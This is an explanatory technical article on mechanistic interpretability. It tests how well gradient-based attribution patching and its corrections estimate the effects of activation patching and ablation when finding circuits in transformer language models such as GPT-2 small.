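# Testing sparse circuits found by gradients with large causal interventions

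## What circuits, gradients and ablations are

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Even a small language model has too many internal parts to test in every combination, so researchers often use gradients to score all the parts in one pass, then propose the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They test the proposal by ablation, which means overwriting the activations of some parts (the numbers those parts output during a run) and checking whether the behaviour persists. Gradients and ablations measure different things and can give opposite results for the same component.

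### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers and ends with a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. These are the model's components. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

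$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input tokens and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution from the input to one later component and leave it in place everywhere else. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. *MechRL* (2026) describes the graph in the usual way, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and with edges that carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

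The nodes in a circuit can also be features instead of heads or MLPs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so some researchers first use a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation as features. The SAE's encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero on any one token. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's value by a fixed direction and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values. A graph built from these features leaves out whatever the reconstruction loses.

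### The standing example: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and circuit researchers have often used it as a test case since. The task uses ordinary English, and a short algorithm solves it: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

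A circuit needs a metric, a single number read from the output. For IOI, the metric is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus the logit of the subject (John). Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, since other words can follow too. The logit difference ignores those other words. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that it also cancels the effect of any component that raises both logits equally by favouring names in general.

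Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Their output goes to another group, which steers attention away from the repeated name. The last group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues found these heads by hand, working backwards from the logits without using gradients, so later researchers have used the IOI circuit as a reference answer for testing automatic methods.

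### Replacing activations

To find out which components matter, researchers compare two prompts. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. The counterfactual prompt (many papers call it "corrupted") is the same except for a change that alters the answer. For example, the counterfactual prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John". Activation patching uses both prompts, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure as follows.

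1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite the activation of a chosen component with the saved one, and let the rest of the model compute from there.
3. Read the change in the metric, then repeat for the next component.

The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. In the pair above, both sentences have two names and repeat one of them. A component that only detects that a name should come next has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. To reveal more of the mechanism, Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. No name repeats in these sentences, so patching removes both the original names and the information that one of them is duplicated.

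The direction of copying also matters. Copying counterfactual activations into the clean run ("noising") shows which components the behaviour needs. Copying clean activations into the counterfactual run ("denoising") shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric. In an AND gate, a later component fires only if A and B both do. Overwriting either one breaks the clean run, so noising finds both, but restoring only one in the counterfactual run has no effect. In an OR gate, A or B alone is enough, so noising only one does no harm, while denoising either one restores the output. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both directions and combining the results.

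Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream of it. Path patching replaces only what the component sends along chosen edges, so a researcher can separate the component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through another head.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Patching components one at a time suggests a circuit. To test it, researchers keep the circuit running and ablate everything else, replacing the other activations with values that carry no information about the current prompt. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's metric. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so every MLP was still in place.

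Many papers rescale this score so that they can compare tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) the formula is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(G) - F(\emptyset)}$$

where $F$ is the average metric, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full graph and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, and an explanation that names only one of them is wrong about how the model works. Hence a further requirement, completeness: the circuit should contain all the parts that contribute. To test it, remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model. The two should still agree,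 so

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(G \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, and Wang and colleagues could only sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads raised no alarm. A greedy search for troublesome sets did, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a cruder circuit, which omitted (among others) the backup heads that take over when an ablation disables the main ones, a case of self-repair. It was about as faithful as the full circuit and already failed on random sets.

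*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" for a weaker test, which ablates the circuit and checks that the metric falls as far as it does when everything is ablated. This is Wang and colleagues' condition for a single set, $K = C$. A circuit can pass this test and still give a different metric value from the full model when some smaller set is ablated from both.

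### Why a gradient gives only a hypothesis

Activation patching costs one run of the model for every component and prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces those runs by an estimate. It treats the metric $M$ as a function of one activation $a$, takes the derivative at the present value, and predicts the effect of changing $a$ to $a'$ by

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

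Two forward runs supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives. For GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching each head at each position. The same gradient-based estimate works for edges. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) summarizes the resulting method, edge attribution patching, as scoring all the edges, then sorting them and keeping the top $k$.

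A gradient can misestimate an ablation's effect because a derivative describes only how the metric responds to very small changes around the current activation. An ablation often changes the activation by a large amount, and every later attention pattern and MLP then computes from the new value. The gradient estimate would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the activation, but transformers contain many thresholds and normalisations, so the slope can change along the way. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for the whole residual stream. The size of the error depends on how the metric curves between the original and ablated values.

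Each derivative also varies one activation while holding the others fixed, so the scores don't capture how components act together. But a circuit is a claim that a set of components suffices and the rest can be removed. Ranking components by score and keeping the top $k$ doesn't test that claim, so the circuit remains a hypothesis until someone runs the model with the other components removed.

Nanda takes the same view of his own method. He calls it exploratory rather than confirmatory, and suggests checking the highest-scoring components with actual activation patching. He argues that, for this use, missing a component does more harm than falsely including one. Ablating the listed components can show that one of them is idle, but it can't reveal a component missing from the list.

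### A worked example

A function of two numbers is enough to show all of this. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a tiny network whose output stops rising once its inputs add up to 1. Written as a formula it is

$$M = \min(1, a + b)$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of two components and $M$ the metric. Both outputs are 1 on the half of the prompts that show the behaviour and 0 on the other half.

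On a prompt with $a = b = 1$, the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling, so a small change to either $a$ or $b$ leaves $M$ at 1 and both gradients are 0. Ablating either one alone by setting it to 0 also has no effect, because the sum is still 1 and so is $M$. The local estimate and the large intervention agree, but both are misleading because $M$ depends only on $a$ and $b$.

The result reverses on the other half of the prompts, where $a = b = 0$. There $M$ has a slope of 1 in each activation, and setting either activation to 1 raises $M$ to 1, as the gradient predicts. This is the same OR gate, which denoising finds and noising misses. If both activations are restored, however, the two local estimates add up to 2, twice the maximum value of $M$.

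On the earlier prompt with $a = b = 1$, removing both together can lower $M$. How far $M$ falls depends on the replacement rule, the choice of what to write in place of the ablated activation.

Zero ablation sets each activation to 0, so the sum is 0 and $M$ drops by 1. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on an activation's average level as a fixed offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the information.

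Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average over a set of prompts, here 0.5. This removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. The two averages sum to 1, just enough to reach the ceiling, so $M$ stays at 1 and the drop is 0. But neither component ever outputs 0.5. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records the standing objection that both mean and zero ablation take a model too far from activations that could actually occur.

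Resample ablation addresses the complaint by replacing an activation with a real one from another prompt, drawn from a stated donor set. Suppose the donor set is all the prompts. If $a$ and $b$ each get their own donor, both are 0 a quarter of the time. $M$ falls by 1 in those cases and is otherwise unchanged, so the average drop is 0.25. If one donor supplies both, they are both 0 half of the time, and the average drop is 0.5. *Causal scrubbing* describes a test built on such swaps, and its appendix discusses whether to use one donor or several, calling the options "reasonable experiments that correspond to subtly different hypotheses". By default, the test uses one donor for all the unimportant inputs of the same node, which would give an average drop of 0.5 here.

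| What replaces $a$ and $b$ | Drop in $M$, one removed | Drop in $M$, both removed | The question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1 | What happens if the components output nothing at all? |
| Their means | 0 | 0 | Does $M$ need them to vary with the prompt, if their usual level stays? |
| Values from two independent donors | 0 | 0.25 on average | What if each has a normal value, unrelated to the prompt and to the other? |
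| Values from one donor | 0 | 0.5 on average | What if the two still match each other but belong to another prompt? |

Each of the four numbers in the third column is correct for its own question, but none is the true importance of $a$ and $b$. If a paper reports one of them without its replacement rule, readers can't tell what was measured. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a fourth rule, in which the constant is fitted to harm the model's performance least. If the fitting uses only the prompts with $a = b = 1$, any two constants that sum to at least 1 are optimal, and the drop is again 0.

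The donor set deserves as much care as the rule. Resampling both lowers $M$ by 1 if the donors come only from prompts with $a = b = 0$, and changes nothing if they come only from prompts with $a = b = 1$. The choice of prompts used to measure $M$ also matters. Averaged over all the prompts, $M$ is 0.5 before any ablation and still 0.5 after ablation with a single donor, even though its value no longer depends on the prompt.

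Suppose someone builds a circuit from the gradients at $a = b = 1$. Both scores are 0, so the circuit is empty. Under zero ablation, the empty circuit gives $M = 0$, while the full model gives $M = 1$. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit matches the full model's metric on all of those prompts, and the rescaled faithfulness score becomes 0 divided by 0. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude more generally in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

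## How far a gradient misses the effect of replacing one component

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of a Taylor series, so its error is whatever the later terms add up to. Let $a$ be a component's activation, a vector, and let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that patching makes to it. The metric after the patch is

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

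Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to each pair of entries of $a$. It describes how the slope changes as the activation moves, and $\delta^\top H\delta$ is the curvature of $M$ in the direction of the patch. $\Phi(\delta)$ stands for everything of third order and above. The true effect is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and the attribution patching estimate is $\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, subtract one from the other to get the error:

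$$E = \Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Doubling the size of the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term, and the remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ can grow faster still. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the path, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ for each attention head from three points on the path from $a$ to $a'$. The resulting bound held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some violations are unsurprising because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

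### Flat slopes and cancelling paths

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying the current position's query vector with that token's key vector. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that when only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a logistic curve, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This curve is almost flat at both ends, where the softmax is saturated.

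Suppose patching lowers $s$ from 8 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.003. Anyone ranking keys by gradient would put this one near the bottom.

The repair in AtP\*, the method that Kramár and colleagues built, is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. For a query,

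$$\hat\Delta_{\text{query}} = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}$$

where $A_k$ is the present weight on token $k$ and $A'_k$ is the weight after the patch. In the example above, this gives the correct change of −0.88 in the weight. Doing it for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward runs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a counterfactual about Beijing and China. Many of the components that the plain gradient ranked far too low were keys and queries whose attention weights had changed a lot, and most of the improvement came from this one repair.

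A threshold causes the same problem. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If patching moves its input from −1 to 3, its output rises by 3, but the first and second derivatives at −1 are both exactly zero. No formula that uses derivatives only at the starting point can recover this effect. The recomputation in AtP\* doesn't help because it applies only to attention. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the activation after the activation function, so $\delta$ is the change of 3 in the output.

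Gradients can also fail when the slope isn't flat. A component may affect the metric both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, to −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

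Kramár and colleagues handle cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combine the absolute values:

$$\hat c_{\text{GradDrop}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_{\ell}\right|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model whose whole indirect effect of −0.9 ran through one layer, the example would yield one estimate of 1.0, ten of 0.01 and one of 0, which combine to 0.1. That this equals the true effect is luck. GradDrop's purpose is only to stop such components from vanishing from the ranking.

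To check for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop had moved up most. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so their indirect effects cancelled most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so its ratio isn't evidence for or against cancellation. GradDrop's benefit also shrank when they averaged over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

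As Nanda suggested, Kramár and colleagues use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then patch the top entries to measure their actual effects. To look for missed components, they patch random subsets of the components not on the shortlist and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. If effects roughly add up, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect missed.

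### Averaging the slope along the way

A flat slope at the starting point matters less if the estimate also uses the slopes further on. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for attributing a network's output to its inputs, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\text{IG} = \delta\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt$$

For $M = \min(1, a+b)$, integrating the gradient along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each component a score of 0.5, since both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a handful of points on the line.

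That result comes from moving $a$ and $b$ together. If only $a$ moves from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 0, integrated gradients gives $a$ the full effect of 1, the same as activation patching. Zhang and Wang stress this difference. Moving one head at a time recovers each head's exact patching effect if the points are dense enough, but every head then needs its own backward passes. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, ten points per head means 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimated about 25 days of GPU time for one task. Moving all heads together needs only ten passes per prompt, but each score mixes a head's own effect with its interactions with other heads.

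### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead compute the largest missing term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, and add it to the estimate. This needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full Hessian $H$, which would take a lot of computation to write out. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$. A second differentiates the number $g\cdot\delta$ to give $H\delta$, which is then multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top$ to get the missing term. On GPT-2 small, this took 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 for the plain gradient.

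A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. Take the logistic curve again and lower $s$ from 2 to −8. The true change is −0.88 and the gradient predicts −1.05, which is fairly close. Adding the curvature term gives −5.05, an impossible change for a weight that lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into $K$ equal steps and take a fresh gradient and curvature at the start of each:

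$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of $K^2$. For the saturated weight that moved from $s = 8$ to $s = -2$, the single correction gives −0.02, hardly better than the gradient alone. Five steps give −0.95, and the true value is −0.88.

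Zhang and Wang tested this on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were IOI, factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For their main measure, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest patching effects, then divided by the range of the true effects.

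| Model and task | Gradient alone | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too costly |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
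| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

One step lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 4% and 92%. In the other case, Pythia-410M on IOI, one step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only a fifth below that of the plain gradient. Zhang and Wang also claim a reduction of 72–90% for attention heads on this measure, but many of the 14 cases fall short of that. Their figures instead match the reductions in median error over all heads and prompts. The median error was already low with the plain gradient (5.1% in GPT-2 small), so the gradient is close for a typical head but much further off for the few heads that a circuit depends on.

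Curvature can't easily explain the errors on the factual tasks. Integrating the gradient along one head's path should recover the effect of patching that head, but with ten points the error on Pythia-410M is still 63.91%. Using more points doesn't always help: on IOI in the same model, going from 10 to 35 points raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. An error that remains with more points probably has another source, perhaps a difference between the intervention in the formula and the one that produced the reference values.

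### A head that the gradient ranking drops

Such errors can leave a component out of a circuit. Zhang and Wang patched each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 50 IOI prompts. Head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, less than a quarter of that, and ranked 27th. The hand-built IOI circuit has 26 heads, including L4H11, so a researcher who kept the top 26 by gradient would have missed it by one place.

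The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, recovering about 40% of the shortfall, and moved the head up to 12th. The estimate is still far too low, but the head is now included in a cut at 15 or 20 heads. At 20, the gradient's list shared 19 heads with the list from real patching, and the corrected list shared all 20. The rank correlation between the full rankings hardly changed (0.568 before and 0.567 after), so the correction matters mainly for heads near the cut.

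Zhang and Wang propose a score for finding such heads without patching them:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

This ratio is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. For L4H11 it is $(0.404 - 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$, so the curvature term, which is the leading term the estimate omits, is larger than the estimate. They suggest treating any ratio above about 0.3 as suspect.

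Zhang and Wang tested the threshold on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The threshold caught 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (the precision). In a sample of 100 components, it would flag about 40 estimates, 14 of them bad, and miss two other bad ones. This is tolerable for a filter, since a needless correction only takes extra computing time. The score separated good from bad estimates far better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. The share of components flagged also varies with the sample. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by just 10%.

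A component can be flagged even when the correction fails to fix its estimate. In the saturated softmax example, $\tilde R$ is 5, a clear warning, but the one-step correction barely changes the estimate. For the ReLU neuron, the estimate and the curvature are both zero. Zhang and Wang flag every component whose estimate is zero, including this one, but the correction adds nothing here, and only a real patch can measure the neuron's effect.

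### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component. Their evidence comes from neurons, for which they compared the curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's input $z$ to the curvature of its activation function, $f''(z)$. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the gradient with $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

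The comparison leaves out a factor, however. Write $u = f(z)$ for the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term contains the neuron's own curvature, $f''(z)$, multiplied by $dM/du$, the metric's sensitivity to this neuron. That sensitivity varies between neurons and can be positive or negative, so $f''(z)$ on its own could be unrelated to the total even if the first term made up nearly all of it.

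Zhang and Wang's other results suggest that it often does. Patching a neuron before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it afterwards, as Kramár and colleagues note, and the downstream network is identical. Only the gradient estimate differs, because one version has to approximate $f$ by a straight line. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, where little more than a normalisation and a linear map separates a neuron from the logits, the error before the function was still 33.3% for a single logit. (With the log-probability of the right answer as the metric, which passes through one more softmax, it was 40.9%.)

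For neurons, much of the error seems to come from the activation function, and measuring after it removes most of the problem without extra computation. For heads, any curvature must come from later layers, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map. Their diagnosis is right for L4H11, and the correction covers both terms of the equation.

### Changing the backward pass

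Another group of methods still needs only a single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs, so the estimate becomes $\delta\cdot\rho$. It computes $\rho$ by holding the attention weights, the scale factor in layer normalisation, and the gate in each activation function constant at their present values, which makes the network close to linear. (A GELU neuron, for instance, outputs its input $z$ times a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$.)

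RelP corrects the estimates for the residual stream, where normalisation makes the response to a large change nonlinear, and for the first MLP of GPT-2 small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A single layer with very wrong estimates can make the correlation low, though, and the correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true size.

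The gains on attention outputs were smaller, and the rule for attention may be part of the reason. In RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so $\rho$ omits a component's influence on where later heads attend. The IOI circuit relies on that influence to direct its name movers. In AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues spend extra computing time to calculate the change in attention weights correctly. RelP also doesn't help with a neuron below its threshold, because it holds the neuron's gate at zero.

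GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, addresses redistribution in the softmax. Attention weights sum to 1, so lowering one raises the others. If the other tokens carry the same information, the head's output barely changes and the gradient is small, even though the head uses the token. Zhang and Wang describe GIM as removing the part of the softmax gradient that represents this redistribution. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, add that GIM also adjusts the gradient through normalisation.

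Zhang and Wang's results for GIM are mixed. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, it cut the error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On the five most important heads it did worse than the plain gradient in 12 of 13 cases, and on GPT-2 IOI the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. GIM may improve the typical head at the expense of the largest ones. Patching a single component also causes redistribution in later heads, which is part of the patch's effect. A method that removes this redistribution from the gradient will therefore disagree with the patch, but the disagreement doesn't show that the method picks worse circuits. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that GIM targets how well a set of edges reproduces the behaviour.

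Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP\* is less informative. In the 20-prompt test, AtP\* lowered the error on heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the one-step curvature correction lowered it to 1.0%. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* because no official code existed, and their description differs from the original. They say GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block each layer in turn. They also list AtP\* as needing one backward pass, although GradDrop needs one per layer. They left RelP out of their main comparison because it works on larger units, so no result shows whether RelP or the curvature correction estimates single heads better.

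### Measuring a few errors to correct the rest

Zhang and colleagues observe that the errors of attribution patching follow patterns. Many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and each component tends to have a similar error across prompts of the same task. Their method, Guided-AP, measures the effects of a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to adjust the estimates for the others.

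1. Estimate every component's effect with the gradient and sort the components by the size of the estimate.
2. Divide the list into eight equal groups and patch a few components from each, 64 in total.
3. Take the median error of those 64 and add it to the estimate of every component that no one has patched.
4. Patch the components with the largest estimates as well, until the budget of 256 is used up.

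On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates by the median error of an evenly spread sample lowered the average error by 17% for IOI, 20% for subject–verb agreement and 26% for factual completion, compared with a baseline that used the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. The sample must be evenly spread because components with large estimates have unusual errors. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the 256 largest estimates instead, the shift raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for IOI on Gemma. The errors also only tend to share a sign. On Gemma, three quarters or more of them had the same sign in only about half of the cases.

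The same experiments let us compare how much compute the other corrections need. The figures below are for IOI on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patch the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Same, ranked by AtP\* | 1.286% | 3.46 |
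| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patch every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. It was probably almost exact for the neurons it corrected, because integrated gradients gave the same 1.313%, and the remaining error was in the thousands of neurons it didn't correct. Patching needs only forward runs, which a GPU can process in batches. Zhang and Wang needed much less computation because they computed one Hessian product for all components at once. By their description, though, each component's estimate then includes its interactions with the others, which the effect of patching it alone does not.

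Patching results from earlier prompts can also correct Guided-AP's estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues patched selected heads on 50 calibration prompts and recorded each head's average error. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without patching any of the new prompts. On factual completion, this removed 75–79% of the error in the average estimates for two Qwen models. They project that, where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

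A correction improves an average estimate only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On IOI with Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their choice of calibration data caused this. They had patched each head mainly on prompts where its gradient estimate was large, and the estimate's error on those prompts differed from its error on the rest.

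## Whether circuits chosen by gradients reproduce the behaviour under ablation

Researchers have to run the proposed circuit with everything else ablated, because even an exact score for every component wouldn't show that the highest-scoring ones can do the task together.

### From edge scores to a faithfulness curve

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used a typical procedure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, working mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count.

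1. Score every edge. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching computes $(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$. Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient at $v$'s input.
2. Choose $n$ edges. The simplest way is to take the $n$ largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which starts at the logits and keeps adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.
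3. Remove dead ends, meaning components left with no incoming or no outgoing edge.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value.
5. Compute the metric, rescale it, and repeat for other values of $n$ to get a curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

In step 4, the input to component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

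where $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The value $z_u$ is now $u$'s output in the current run, so any damage upstream carries through to later components.

The rescaling is the faithfulness formula from the first section. Ablating every edge here is equivalent to running the counterfactual prompt, so a circuit with metric $m$ scores $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's metric on the clean and counterfactual prompts. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues measured $b = 3.80$ and $b' = 0.03$, so a faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

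A score of 0.85 can mean much less on other tasks. In the Gender-Bias task, the model continues sentences such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is the stereotyped pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's. The counterfactual prompt replaces the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever calls for the other pronoun. Here $b = 0.88$ and $b' = -3.22$, so a circuit that gives both pronouns equal logits scores 0.79. A logit difference of 0.27, less than a third of the full model's, is enough to score 0.85.

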